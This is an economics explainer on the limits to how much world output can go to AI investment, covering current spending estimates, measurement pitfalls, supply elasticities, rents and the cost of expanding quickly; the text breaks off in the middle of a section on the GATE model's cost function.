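# Physical and economic limits on how much world output can go to AI investment

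## What does it mean to spend a share of world output on AI, and how large is the share now?

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, which companies install in data centres that use large amounts of electricity. Spending on this equipment has risen steeply since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and many forecasts of AI progress assume that it will keep rising for years. Whether it can depends partly on how much the world produces and how much of that could go to AI, so economists often express AI investment as a share of output. AI investment here means spending on AI chips, servers, networks, data centres and their power supply, plus research where a source includes it. In 2026 it is roughly 0.6% to 0.8% of world output. The share is considerably higher in the United States, where most of the construction takes place.

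### Output, investment and compute

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The bread a family buys is a final good, but the flour the baker bought to make it is not counted separately because the price of the bread already includes it. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the October 2026 forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts GWP for 2026 at just over $128 trillion, including $32.64 trillion from the United States and $21.55 trillion from China.

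Statisticians also divide GDP by what the output is for. Consumption is what households buy for their own use, such as a monthly chatbot subscription. Investment is the purchase of things that will help to produce other things in later years, such as a server or the building around it. Government purchases and trade complete the sum:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

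A law firm that pays for a chatbot for its staff adds to none of these directly. The chatbot is an intermediate input, like the baker's flour, and its value shows up only in the price of the firm's legal services. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) point out that most AI production is an intermediate input of this kind and so nets out of GDP, while the rest is spread across dozens of industry categories, from cloud computing to professional services. The standard accounts have no single line for AI, so anyone who wants to know its share has to piece together an estimate.

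Nominal spending is the money paid, and real quantity is the amount of equipment or work it buys, measured by adjusting spending for price changes. If a company pays $100 for ten chips one year and $150 for ten identical chips the next, its nominal spending rises by half but its real quantity stays the same.

Compute is computing capacity for training and running AI. Researchers often count it in equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US compute grew faster than spending on it between 2024 and 2025. Spending, valued at rental prices, rose 142%, from $90 billion to $219 billion, while compute rose 214%, to the equivalent of 10.7 million H100s. Dividing spending by compute gives about $26,500 per H100-equivalent in 2024 and $20,500 in 2025, a fall of 23%.

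That fall comes entirely from the switch to newer and more efficient chips, because Korinek and McKelvey held the rental price of each type of chip constant. Their method therefore leaves out any rise in the price of a given chip, and Apricitas (2026), a newsletter on the US economy, reported early in the year that computer prices were rising at close to a record pace. The result also depends on how computing is measured. A Federal Reserve (2026) note plots the cost of leading chips per unit of calculating speed and per unit of memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Counting speed alone probably understates what newer chips can do, since their memory and connections have improved too.

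Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of AI software. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two thirds a year, so one unit does the work that took three the year before. By these figures, US spending grew 2.4-fold in 2025, compute 3.1-fold and effective compute for training about ninefold. Forecasts of AI progress depend mostly on the growth of effective compute, while the limits on how much output AI can absorb apply to spending.

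### Why published shares differ

Published estimates of US spending on AI in 2026 range from under 1% to 3.5% of GDP, mostly because they count different things.

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, offers one of the narrowest measures. Writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, she estimated that AI infrastructure made up about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure made up about 1.5%, up from an average of about 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. To separate AI from ordinary computing, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in the share of GDP spent on computers and related equipment to the present, and attributed everything above it to AI. It then added data-centre construction and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment.

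The method's weak point is its assumption about what would have happened without AI. It understates AI spending if companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI servers, and overstates it if ordinary purchases have also risen above trend. Epoch AI checked the result against other data and found that the growth since mid-2023 closely tracks both US net imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, which makes a large overstatement less likely.

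In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) put total business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and the construction of data-centre shells at 2.5% of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. This is 1 percentage point above Juniewicz's 1.5% for all computing, but the two estimates are roughly consistent. Klein's categories are wider, and their normal level was already 0.6 points higher before the boom. The other 0.4 points are the difference between Juniewicz's rise of 0.8 points above normal in the first quarter and Klein's rise of 1.2 points in the third, and spending grew quickly between those two quarters.

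Including software widens the range of estimates further. Apricitas combined data centres, computers and all software investment to get more than $1 trillion a year, or 3.5% of US GDP, of which over $750 billion is software. Apricitas argues that a growing part of software development now goes into training, deploying and integrating AI. That is surely true, but Klein found that business investment in software has stayed on its pre-ChatGPT trend. Either AI work has displaced other software work almost one for one, or its effect on the total is still small. Either way, the full $750 billion is a poor measure of what AI has added. Epoch AI's estimate has the opposite problem of leaving out relevant investment, since none of its three components includes power stations or the grid. Yet data centres are one reason US investment in electricity generation is running near a record $110 billion a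 year, by Apricitas's figures.

Company accounts also differ from national statistics in that they include what a company builds in any country, whereas US GDP statistics record only what happens in the United States. An earlier article in Klein's newsletter, The Overshoot, calculated that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies equalled about 2% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is well above Juniewicz's figures for the same quarter of 0.8% for AI and even 1.5% for all computing. Epoch AI assumed in its networking estimate that about 70% of such companies' spending takes place in the United States. Applying that fraction to the 2% gives 1.4%, close to Juniewicz's figure for all computing. The match is partly coincidence, since the five companies also buy things other than computing equipment and other American businesses also buy computers.

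Imported equipment counts towards a country's AI investment but adds nothing to its GDP. When an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, US investment and US imports both rise by $100 million, and the two cancel out in the formula for GDP. The production appears in Taiwan's GDP as an export. Most of the computers in American data centres come from abroad, chiefly from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia, and the IMF expects these imports to offset the boost that AI gives to US output, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). Taiwan's economy grew by 8.7% in 2025 (IMF, *Statistical Appendix*, 2026). For the world as a whole, the mismatch between investment and output disappears, because one country's imports are another's exports.

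A final source of error is double counting. Suppose a cloud company buys chips from Nvidia for $10 billion and rents them to an AI developer for $4 billion a year. The $10 billion appears as both Nvidia's revenue and the cloud company's capital spending, and the $4 billion appears as the developer's computing bill. The investment is only $10 billion, because there is one set of chips. Adding any of these figures together counts the same chips more than once. Korinek and McKelvey's $219 billion figure measures the value of using chips for a year, so it should not be added to the cost of buying them either.

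Klein notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have so far mostly rented compute from larger companies, like the developer in this example. Both now plan to invest in their own data centres. As they do, totals that cover only the large cloud companies will begin to leave out part of the investment.

### The current figures side by side

The research firm TS Lombard expects AI and data-centre infrastructure to take about 2% of US GDP over 2026 as a whole (Roeloffs 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). The table lists this estimate with the others.

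| Source | Period | Share of US GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | Computers above the 2015–2022 trend, data-centre construction, networking equipment |
| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | 1.5% (0.7% in 2015–2022) | All computing infrastructure |
| The Overshoot | First quarter of 2026 | 2% (1% a year earlier) | All capital spending by five cloud companies, in any country |
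| Roeloffs | 2026, forecast | 2% | AI and data-centre infrastructure |
| Klein | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% (1.3% in 2009–2024) | All business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells |
| Apricitas | Early 2026 | 3.5% | Data centres, computers and all software |

The increases in AI spending above normal, 0.8% of US GDP at the start of 2026 and about 1.2% by the third quarter, come closest to measuring the output that has already shifted to AI. That makes them the most useful numbers for judging how much more the economy could redirect.

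The spending plans of the largest technology companies give a more current view, because the companies revise them every three months. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists the plans for 2026 as of the end of October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $135–145 billion at Meta and $170 billion at Microsoft, for a total of $720–740 billion. In January the four companies had planned about $640 billion. Apricitas estimated their 2025 total at $370 billion, and Tom's Hardware (2026) put it at about $410 billion. By either estimate, the total will have nearly doubled in a year.

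In the October plans, Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The company had the money to buy that capacity but could not yet get it.

Paying for all this has become harder too. Investment has to come out of somebody's savings, and until recently the big technology companies could fund theirs from their own income. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion, but that was too small to cover the other three companies' shortfall. Further growth will have to draw more on the savings of lenders and shareholders, who could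 invest them elsewhere.

### The share of world output

A world share needs a world total for AI investment, and nobody has an exact one. TS Lombard's forecast for 2026 is $800 billion. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. Dividing each by GWP gives:

- $0.8 trillion ÷ $128 trillion = 0.6%
- $1.0 trillion ÷ $128 trillion = 0.8%

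Company accounts give shares in the same range. The midpoint of the four companies' plans alone is $730 billion, or 0.57% of GWP. Klein's group of six, which adds Oracle and SpaceX, was spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion by the third quarter, or just under 0.8%. Some of this money would have gone into data centres, warehouses and rockets without an AI boom, so Epoch AI's method, which counts only spending above trend, would give a lower world figure. The five largest cloud companies were spending about $160 billion a year before the surge. Subtracting that from the four companies' $730 billion leaves $570 billion, or about 0.45% of GWP.

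All of these shares use GWP at market exchange rates. The IMF also publishes a total at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and so gives their output more weight. On that basis, world output in 2026 is about $223 trillion, and the AI share falls to between 0.36% and 0.45%. Market rates are more suitable here because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe, the IT equipment that makes up most of a data centre's cost sells for similar prices everywhere.

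AI spending is also very unevenly distributed across countries. TS Lombard attributes more than 80% of the $800 billion to the United States. At exactly 80%, the US would account for $640 billion, or 2.0% of its GDP, and the rest of the world for $160 billion, or less than 0.2% of its combined output. Some of the American money pays for data centres in other countries, so the gap is somewhat smaller, though still large, when spending is counted by location instead of by owner. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported the IMF's finding that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. A much higher world share would require either an extraordinary effort by those two economies or a building boom in countries where construction has barely begun.

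Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, or 0.22% of that year's GWP. Their share for 2026, at 0.57%, is about two and a half times as large. If the world share of AI investment kept growing at that rate, it would be five times its present size in about three and a half years and twenty times in about six and a half. This extrapolates from only two years of data, but some forecasts of AI progress depend on similar growth.

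So far the rest of the economy has had to give up little. The IMF's April tables imply that world output at market exchange rates will grow by about $3 trillion in real terms in 2026. The four companies' extra spending this year, about $320–360 billion, is roughly a tenth of that, so other activity can still grow while AI takes a larger share. Multiplying the share by five would raise it to 3–4% of GWP, or $4–5 trillion a year at today's level of output, and the increase alone would exceed a year's growth in world output. Multiplying it by twenty would raise it to 12–16%, or $16–20 trillion a year, which approaches China's entire output. If companies and governments tried to reach either level, what would happen to prices, to the amount of compute the money could buy, and to the rest of the economy?

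## Why does ten times the money buy less than ten times the equipment?

A company that needs a hundred more servers can buy them at the going price, because its order is too small to affect that price. But if all the companies that build data centres try to buy ten times as many servers at once, the factories have to run night shifts, hire less experienced staff, pay more for parts and bring old machines back into use, so each further server costs more to make than the last. The buyers also bid against one another for what the factories can deliver. The price rises until orders match supply, so part of the new spending pays for higher prices instead of more servers.

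### Supply elasticity

How much of the spending goes on higher prices depends on the supply elasticity, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, a price rise of 1% brings out 0.5% more equipment, and at an elasticity of 3 it brings out 3% more. If e is the same at every price, the quantity supplied, Q, depends on the price, p, as follows:

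Q = k × p^e

Here k is a constant that reflects the size of the industry. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use the same curve for the supply of compute in their model of how AI affects employment. Total spending, S, is price times quantity. Rearranging the supply curve gives p = (Q/k)^(1/e), so:

S = p × Q = Q^(1 + 1/e) ÷ k^(1/e)

Solving for quantity, and then for price, gives two rules:

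- Q grows in proportion to S^(e/(1+e))
- p grows in proportion to S^(1/(1+e))

The two exponents add up to one because any extra spending that does not buy more equipment goes to higher prices. The table shows the results of these rules for several elasticities. Prices are measured relative to other goods, so any general inflation would add to the increases shown.

| Supply elasticity | Quantity after fivefold spending | Quantity after tenfold spending | Price after tenfold spending | Quantity after twentyfold spending |
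|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 | 1 | 20 |

A small buyer doesn't noticeably raise prices, so ten times the money buys it about ten times the equipment. The AI industry as a whole is large enough to raise them. If the supply elasticity were 1, increasing the industry's spending fivefold, to 3–4% of world output, would buy only 2.2 times as much equipment each year, because prices would also rise to 2.2 times their previous level.

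A constant elasticity is a simplification, and a tenfold increase takes an industry far outside the range where anyone has observed its costs. Elasticity also depends on how much time suppliers have to respond. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, treats compute supply as "likely highly inelastic" over periods too short to build new chip factories. Over a decade, supply could respond much more.

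### One scarce input

A data centre needs chips, memory, buildings, cooling, transformers and electricians, and it cannot run if any of them is missing. Some of these are much easier to expand than others. Suppose that a data centre uses two inputs in fixed proportions and that each accounts for half the initial cost. The price of input A stays constant however much builders buy. The price of input B rises in proportion to the quantity, so its elasticity is 1. Setting the initial number of data centres and the initial spending both to 1, total spending on Q data centres is:

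S = 0.5 × Q + 0.5 × Q²

With spending of 10, Q is 4. The builders pay 2 for input A and 8 for input B, so B, the bottleneck, takes 80% of the money, up from 50%. Each data centre costs 2.5 times as much as before.

If both inputs had an elasticity of 1, tenfold spending would have bought 3.2 data centres, so making half of the inputs available without limit raises the total only to 4. Another tenfold increase in spending, to 100 times the original level, would multiply the number of data centres by just 3.4, because almost all of the money would by then go on input B. As spending grows, the number of data centres it can buy depends more and more on the elasticity of the scarcest input.

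An input can become a bottleneck even if it starts as a small part of the cost. If input B started at only 10% of the cost, tenfold spending would buy 6.5 data centres, and 42% of the money would go to input B. An average of supply conditions across inputs, weighted by their current costs, would therefore overstate how much equipment a large budget can buy.

Fixed proportions are the pessimistic case, because builders can often use less of whatever has become expensive. For example, they can keep old chips in service longer or generate their own power where the grid is full. The easier such substitutions are, the less one scarce input limits the use of the others.

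### Who receives the extra money

In this example, builders pay 8 for input B, but producing it costs only 4, including expenses such as overtime and less efficient machines. The other 4, which is 40% of the entire budget, is what economists call rent, a payment above what the supplier needed in order to produce. Rent arises here because the first unit of input B is still cheap to make but sells for the same price as the last and most expensive one.

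The same calculation works for a single product with constant elasticity e. In Esposito and Zhang's equations, the resources that go into compute are worth e/(1+e) of what buyers pay, and the remaining 1/(1+e) is rent. Rent is therefore two thirds of spending at an elasticity of 0.5, half at 1 and a quarter at 3. It goes to whoever already controls the scarce input: shareholders of companies with working factories, engineers with rare skills, or owners of land that already has a large power connection. Governments collect some of it in tax.

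Rent moves purchasing power from one group to another without using up labour or materials. AI's share of output, measured in money, can therefore overstate what the rest of the economy gives up. If AI took 4% of GWP at an elasticity of 1, the resources it absorbed would be worth about 2% of GWP.

Rents also help to pay for new supply. A chipmaker with high profits can build another factory out of its own income, lenders are more willing to finance its competitors, and high salaries lead more students to train for the work. Whelan (1999), in *Tax Incentives, Material Inputs, and the Supply Curve for Capital Equipment*, shows that when new firms can enter freely, they keep entering until the price just covers their full costs, so a rise in demand has no lasting effect on price. Capping prices early in a boom would save buyers some money but weaken the incentive to expand. High prices do less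 to increase supply when companies doubt that the boom will continue after a new factory is finished, or when the scarce input can't be reproduced, such as a well-placed site.

### Why costs rise even if nobody profiteers

None of this requires suppliers to hold back output or exploit their customers. Whelan derives the supply curve from a large number of firms, none of which can influence the price. Each has a plant of fixed size, so doubling the materials that go into it less than doubles what comes out. If output is materials raised to a power α below 1, every extra unit costs more to make than the one before, and each firm expands until its last unit costs as much as it sells for. Adding up the firms gives a supply curve with a constant elasticity:

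e = α ÷ (1 − α)

In this model, α is also the share of sales revenue the firm spends on inputs it can vary. Whelan's averages for 22 types of equipment imply that materials, energy and labour make up about 72% of sales. An α of 0.72 gives an elasticity of about 2.6 while the number of plants stays the same.

When most of an economy's workers and factories are already busy, making more AI equipment means making less of something else. The first workers to move are the ones best suited to the task. An electrician who wires office towers can start wiring a data centre the next week with little loss of productivity, and a factory that makes servers for banks can make them for AI companies. Later increases have to draw on people and buildings that are less suited to the work. A hotel receptionist might need years of training to become an electrician, and the hotel loses an experienced worker in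 the meantime. People therefore have to give up more of other goods for each additional data centre. The effect is weaker in a recession, when idle workers and factories can switch to AI equipment with little loss of other production.

Esposito and Zhang build this into their model by having compute use up goods that people could otherwise have consumed. The amount used is proportional to Q^(1 + 1/e), so at an elasticity of 1, doubling compute takes four times as many goods. If a government built all the data centres itself and paid every supplier exactly its costs, leaving no rent, it would need a smaller budget for any given amount of compute. But a tenfold increase in that budget would still buy only 3.2 times as much compute, because compute grows with the budget raised to the power e/(1+e), whether the budget includes rents or only real costs.

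The cost rises partly because workers' skills keep them from switching freely between making one kind of equipment and another. *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* (House, Mocanu and Shapiro, 2017) includes this limit in a model of the US economy. In the model, a permanent subsidy for one industry permanently raises wages there relative to wages elsewhere, because the industry has to keep attracting workers who are better suited to other jobs.

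### Evidence from tax credits for equipment

Supply elasticities are hard to measure because prices and quantities change for many reasons at once. Economists look for an event that makes buyers want more of a product without changing what it costs to produce, and compare how far the price and the quantity move. The American investment tax credit looked like such an event. It let a business subtract a percentage of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Congress introduced the credit in 1962, strengthened it in 1974 and abolished it in 1986, and the rate differed between types of equipment.

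*Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (Goolsbee 1997) compared investment tax credits with the prices of 22 types of equipment. It found that a 10% credit raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7%, so sellers captured between a third and two thirds of the benefit. The effect lasted for several years and was largest for equipment with long order backlogs or little competition from imports, as the theory predicts. Wages in the industries that made the equipment also rose. Goolsbee put the short-run supply elasticity at around 1. At that elasticity, ten times the money buys 3.2 times the equipment.

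Later studies cast doubt on this result. Hassett and Hubbard (1998), in *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*, argued that it came from a statistical mistake. Tax rules and equipment prices both drift over decades, and two drifting series can look related when neither affects the other. In Goolsbee's data, they found a clear relationship between the levels of prices and tax incentives, but when they compared year-to-year changes, the estimated effect shrank from 0.19 to 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero.

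Whelan argued instead that equipment was expensive in the years of generous credits because it cost more to make. Congress strengthened the credit in 1974, just as the prices of oil and other raw materials surged, and abolished it after those prices had fallen back. In Whelan's data for 1961–1994, a credit of 10 percentage points was associated with equipment prices about 5% higher in the long run, but this association disappeared once he controlled for energy and material costs. His explanation also fits the 10.5% fall in real equipment investment in 1975, since a boom in demand should have raised investment. Whelan thought that Hassett and Hubbard's year-to-year comparison might be the wrong test, because the credit and prices had never moved closely together from one year to the next, but his own result holds with either method.

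House and colleagues then extended the data to 2009. They reproduced Goolsbee's finding with his original figures, but it largely disappeared with revised statistics and the longer period. In their estimates, a subsidy worth 1% of the purchase price raised equipment purchases by nearly 2%, with little or no effect on prices. American factories increased production by only about 1%, and imports supplied much of the rest.

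Together, the replies make a strong case that the United States could buy somewhat more equipment in those decades without paying much more for it. Whether the AI industry can do the same depends on why supply was so elastic. Hassett and Hubbard point to foreign trade, as does Whelan. Hassett and Hubbard thought it implausible that most individual manufacturers could expand output without higher costs, but they argued that an American buyer could turn to the rest of the world. They found that across 12 industrial countries from 1971 to 1992, equipment prices moved almost exactly one for one with prices in Denmark, their reference country. The United States was an exception, possibly because only its statisticians adjusted for the improving quality of computers.

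A buyer can rely on imports only while it is small compared with the world market. Hassett and Hubbard calculated that a 10% American tax credit would raise US demand for equipment by about 6%. Because the US accounted for about 21% of world investment, world demand would rise by only about 1.2%. They doubted that such a small increase could raise prices by 7%.

A fivefold increase in AI investment would be a far larger change, adding nearly 3% of GWP to demand. Private spending on equipment of all kinds averaged 6.6% of US GDP in the period Whelan studied. If the world spends a similar share and all the new money went on equipment, world demand for equipment would rise by roughly 40%. The increase would also be concentrated in a few specialised products. Whelan estimated that each of his 22 equipment industries bought less than 6% of the output of the industries that supplied it, too little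 to have much effect on the price of its inputs. AI companies buy a much larger share of the most advanced chips, and the world as a whole can't import more from elsewhere.

Buildings provide a partial check on this argument because nobody can import them. House and colleagues found that subsidies did raise the price of business structures, although the size of the effect varied considerably with the method. But a price rise after a temporary subsidy isn't enough to infer how steep the supply curve is. House and Shapiro point out in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* that buyers of something as long-lived as a building can easily buy earlier to get a temporary subsidy. So many do this that the price rises by the full value of the subsidy, whatever the supply elasticity.

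House and colleagues left computers and software out of their estimates because technical progress affects their prices so much. The best data on equipment prices therefore exclude the products that matter most for AI, and none of the studies covers a change in spending close to tenfold. Goolsbee's elasticity of 1 is a reasonable value to try for a worldwide boom, but nobody has measured the elasticity in such a boom.

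### Evidence from research funding

AI companies also spend money on research, where the main input is people. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, notes that spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average wage. If the number of trained scientists is fixed, a subsidy can raise only their wages. One company can still hire more scientists by outbidding another, but companies cannot all do so at once.

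Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this idea on American research and development (R&D), where salaries make up most of the cost. He compared changes in federal research spending with the wages scientists and engineers reported in a large household survey. According to Romer's account of the results, federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP during the military build-up of 1980–1984, and this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5%. If spending on physicists had also risen by 11%, the higher wages would have absorbed more than half of the increase.

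Differences between branches of engineering support this interpretation. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reported that the study, which covered 1968 to 1994, found large wage gains in the branches that military projects relied on, such as aeronautical and electrical engineering, but no such gains in branches that did little military work, such as civil and chemical engineering. A general rise in engineers' pay would have reached both groups.

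Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, because they count higher pay as if it were more research. He also described how this funding can crowd out private research. A computer manufacturer with no government contracts still has to pay electrical engineers the higher wages, so it can afford less research of its own.

More recent evidence contradicts the crowding out. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied industries in many rich countries and individual firms in France. Moretti and his colleagues used changes in military research budgets because governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. A 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to 5–6% more privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm.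 An earlier abstract, reproduced in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, adds that the increase reflected both more people working in R&D and higher labour costs.

Both findings can be true. Public research produces discoveries that make private research more worthwhile, so companies may want to hire more scientists even at higher wages. The additional scientists could also have come from other industries or countries, whose losses would not show up in a comparison between industries. Romer's figures suggest how important foreign recruits can be. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded each year rose by about 6,500, and foreign students accounted for some 4,500 of the increase. One country can recruit researchers abroad, just as it can import machines, but if every country expands AI research at the same time, the additional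 researchers have to come from other work or be newly trained, which takes several years.

### Do scale and learning lower costs instead?

The main objection to this argument is that many products have become cheaper as production has grown. Korinek and McKelvey's figures show this happening in AI, where US spending on compute rose 2.4-fold in 2025 while the cost per H100-equivalent fell by 23%. If larger purchases drive prices up, it seems the cost should have risen.

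A supply curve shows what suppliers would charge for different quantities with today's factories and technology. Buying more means moving along the curve to a higher price, so ten times the money buys less than ten times the equipment. A better chip design or a new factory shifts the entire curve, so that suppliers can offer more at every price. Both usually happen in the same year, and the published price reflects their combined effect.

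Suppose spending on chips rises tenfold and the supply elasticity is 1. Buyers get 3.2 times as many chips and pay 3.2 times as much for each. If better designs also triple the computing capacity of each chip over the same period, buyers get 9.5 times as much compute, and its cost per unit rises by only 5%. With the same design progress and no increase in spending, that cost would have fallen by two thirds, so the extra demand slightly more than offset the gain from better designs. Someone who looked only at the cost of compute would miss this and wrongly conclude that supply was almost unlimited.

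Demand can raise prices even when technical progress is pushing them down. US producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26.0% in the year to April 2026, the largest increase in records going back to 1984, according to *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026).

If chip designs would have improved at the same pace anyway, their progress gives the world more compute but does not change how much more a larger budget buys. The objection is stronger where the spending itself causes the improvement. Workers and engineers get better at making a product as they make more of it. Economists call this learning by doing, and often model it by assuming that unit costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total ever produced doubles. Larger factories can also have lower unit costs. Whelan cites a 1993 study by Shea that found downward-sloping supply curves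 for aircraft and construction machinery, meaning that higher demand made these products cheaper.

Learning can be added to the spending formula. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 20%, costs fall in proportion to cumulative output raised to the power 0.32. Assuming that cumulative output eventually grows by the same factor as annual output, quantity becomes proportional to:

S^(1 ÷ (1 + 1/e − 0.32))

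With a 20% learning rate, tenfold spending buys 9.7 times the equipment instead of 5.6 times at an elasticity of 3, so learning almost cancels the price rise. At an elasticity of 1, it buys 3.9 times instead of 3.2 times, and learning would have to halve costs with every doubling to cancel the price rise completely. The 20% rate is only an illustration, but in general learning can offset the price rise where supply is already fairly elastic, and it helps much less where an input is scarce.

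Learning also takes time because it depends on an industry's cumulative output. If a factory has made the same number of machines every year for ten years and then quadruples its output, its cumulative output rises by only 40% in the first year. At the 20% rate, that lowers costs by about 10%. The factory has to find four times the parts and most of the additional workers in that same year.

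## Why does expanding quickly cost more than expanding slowly?

Suppliers can respond to higher prices by building new factories, but this takes time. A buyer in a hurry can pay extra to get some of that supply sooner. The price of AI equipment therefore depends on how fast the industry tries to grow as well as on how much it buys.

### Why supply takes time to respond

Construction accounts for much of the delay. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) measured how long large investment projects, such as steel plants and airport terminals, take in India. The median was 2.5 years, and a tenth of projects took 10 years or more. A project 1% larger took 0.18% longer, so one ten times larger would take about 50% longer.

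Equipment usually arrives sooner than buildings. *Investment and Time to Plan* (Himmelberg, del Boca and colleagues, 2005) found that in a panel of Italian firms, structures took two to three years, while equipment showed no delay beyond a single period of the data. A firm that orders a few machines relies on factories that are already running. But if the whole AI industry wants several times as many machines, their makers first need new factories, and equipment then takes as long as buildings.

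Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* applies this reasoning to AI developers. Renting existing chips takes almost no time, but investing hundreds of billions of dollars requires new chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. This estimate is rough, since the same article later puts the added time at eight months and calls four months plausible.

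Training workers takes time, and it lowers output at first because experienced electricians or engineers have to stop their own work to teach. Buyers of specialised machines often have to queue. If a company can make 100 machines a year and receives orders for 300, the last customer waits three years. That customer can pay to move up the queue, but then someone else has to wait longer.

Haste also causes mistakes. A builder who pours foundations before the design is final may have to break them up. *Pro-Cyclical Petroleum Investments and Cost Overruns in Norway*, a study of oil projects over a long period, links cost overruns to booms, when suppliers run short of capacity and expertise, prices rise, and projects become harder to manage.

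### What economists know about the cost of speed

An adjustment cost is the extra cost of expanding a stock of equipment quickly instead of slowly. Wu (2015), in *Investment frictions and aggregate output loss*, lists three forms that economists model: a cost that rises with the square of investment, a fixed cost of investing at all, and irreversibility, which means that a firm cannot get its money back by selling what it has built. The squared form is the usual choice for a whole economy:

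Total spending = I + a × I² ÷ (2K)

I is the value of the new equipment at its normal cost, K is the value of the existing stock, and a, measured in years, determines how much expanding quickly adds to the cost. Suppose K is 100 and a is one year. Doubling the stock in one year costs 150. Doubling it over ten years, by adding 10 a year, costs about 104 in total, ignoring wear.

Epoch AI's GATE model sets *a* to one year for ordinary capital, but its documentation cites estimates from roughly 0.1 to 10 years. In an economy that adds 10% to its capital each year, these estimates would raise the cost of investment by between 0.5% and 50%.

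Some economists assume instead that the cost depends on how much investment changes from year to year. A factory that has made 1,000 machines a year for a decade can easily make another 1,000, however large that is relative to the number in use, but would struggle to make 2,000. In *Investment Adjustment Costs*, Groth and Khan (2010) estimated this type of cost for 18 US manufacturing industries and found that it was small. However, an industry growing at an ordinary pace can draw builders and machine makers from other industries, and there is less scope for this in a worldwide boom concentrated in a few products.

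Individual projects offer more direct evidence that speed raises costs. After 2015, Indian regulators made banks set aside more money against bad loans, and the affected banks lent less. Fernandes and Rigato found that firms more exposed to the cut in lending started fewer new projects but finished existing ones sooner. Scarcer credit made early income more valuable, so these firms hurried. They would presumably have hurried before if finishing sooner had added no cost. During the Second World War, crews worked around the clock to build the Pentagon, and its cost rose from a budgeted $35 million to $63 million, though haste may not explain the whole overrun.

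Building faster can sometimes save money. *Time Compression (Dis)Economies*, by Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, studied 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and estimated that finishing a month sooner would save $6.3 million on average. Only 12% of the projects would have cost more. Firms pay crews and interest for longer on slow projects, so many may work below the cheapest speed. Yet *Speed and Tobin's Q*, which the two wrote with Yeung, starts from the premise that acceleration generally raises costs. Both can be true if going faster saves money up to some pace and costs money beyond it. AI companies are already building in a hurry, so they have probably already made most of these savings.

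A single project can be built much faster than a whole industry can expand, because its owner can outbid others for chips and construction crews. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers one to two years typical.

### The cost function in GATE

GATE uses a steeper function for compute than for ordinary capital:

I_Q = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × ((a × I_q × H ÷ Q + 1)^χ − 1)

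- I_Q is total spending on new compute, in dollars a year.
- I_q is what the same equipment would cost in an infinitely slow expansion.
- Q is the existing stock of compute, in calculations a year.
- H is hardware efficiency, the calculations a year that a dollar of equipment provides at that slow pace.
- a is the adjustment timescale in years. A longer timescale makes any given rate of expansion more expensive.
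- χ, the Greek letter chi, is the exponent that sets how steeply costs climb.

New compute each year is I_q × H. Calling this x when it is a share of the existing stock, and dividing total spending by I_q, gives the cost per unit relative to an infinitely slow expansion:

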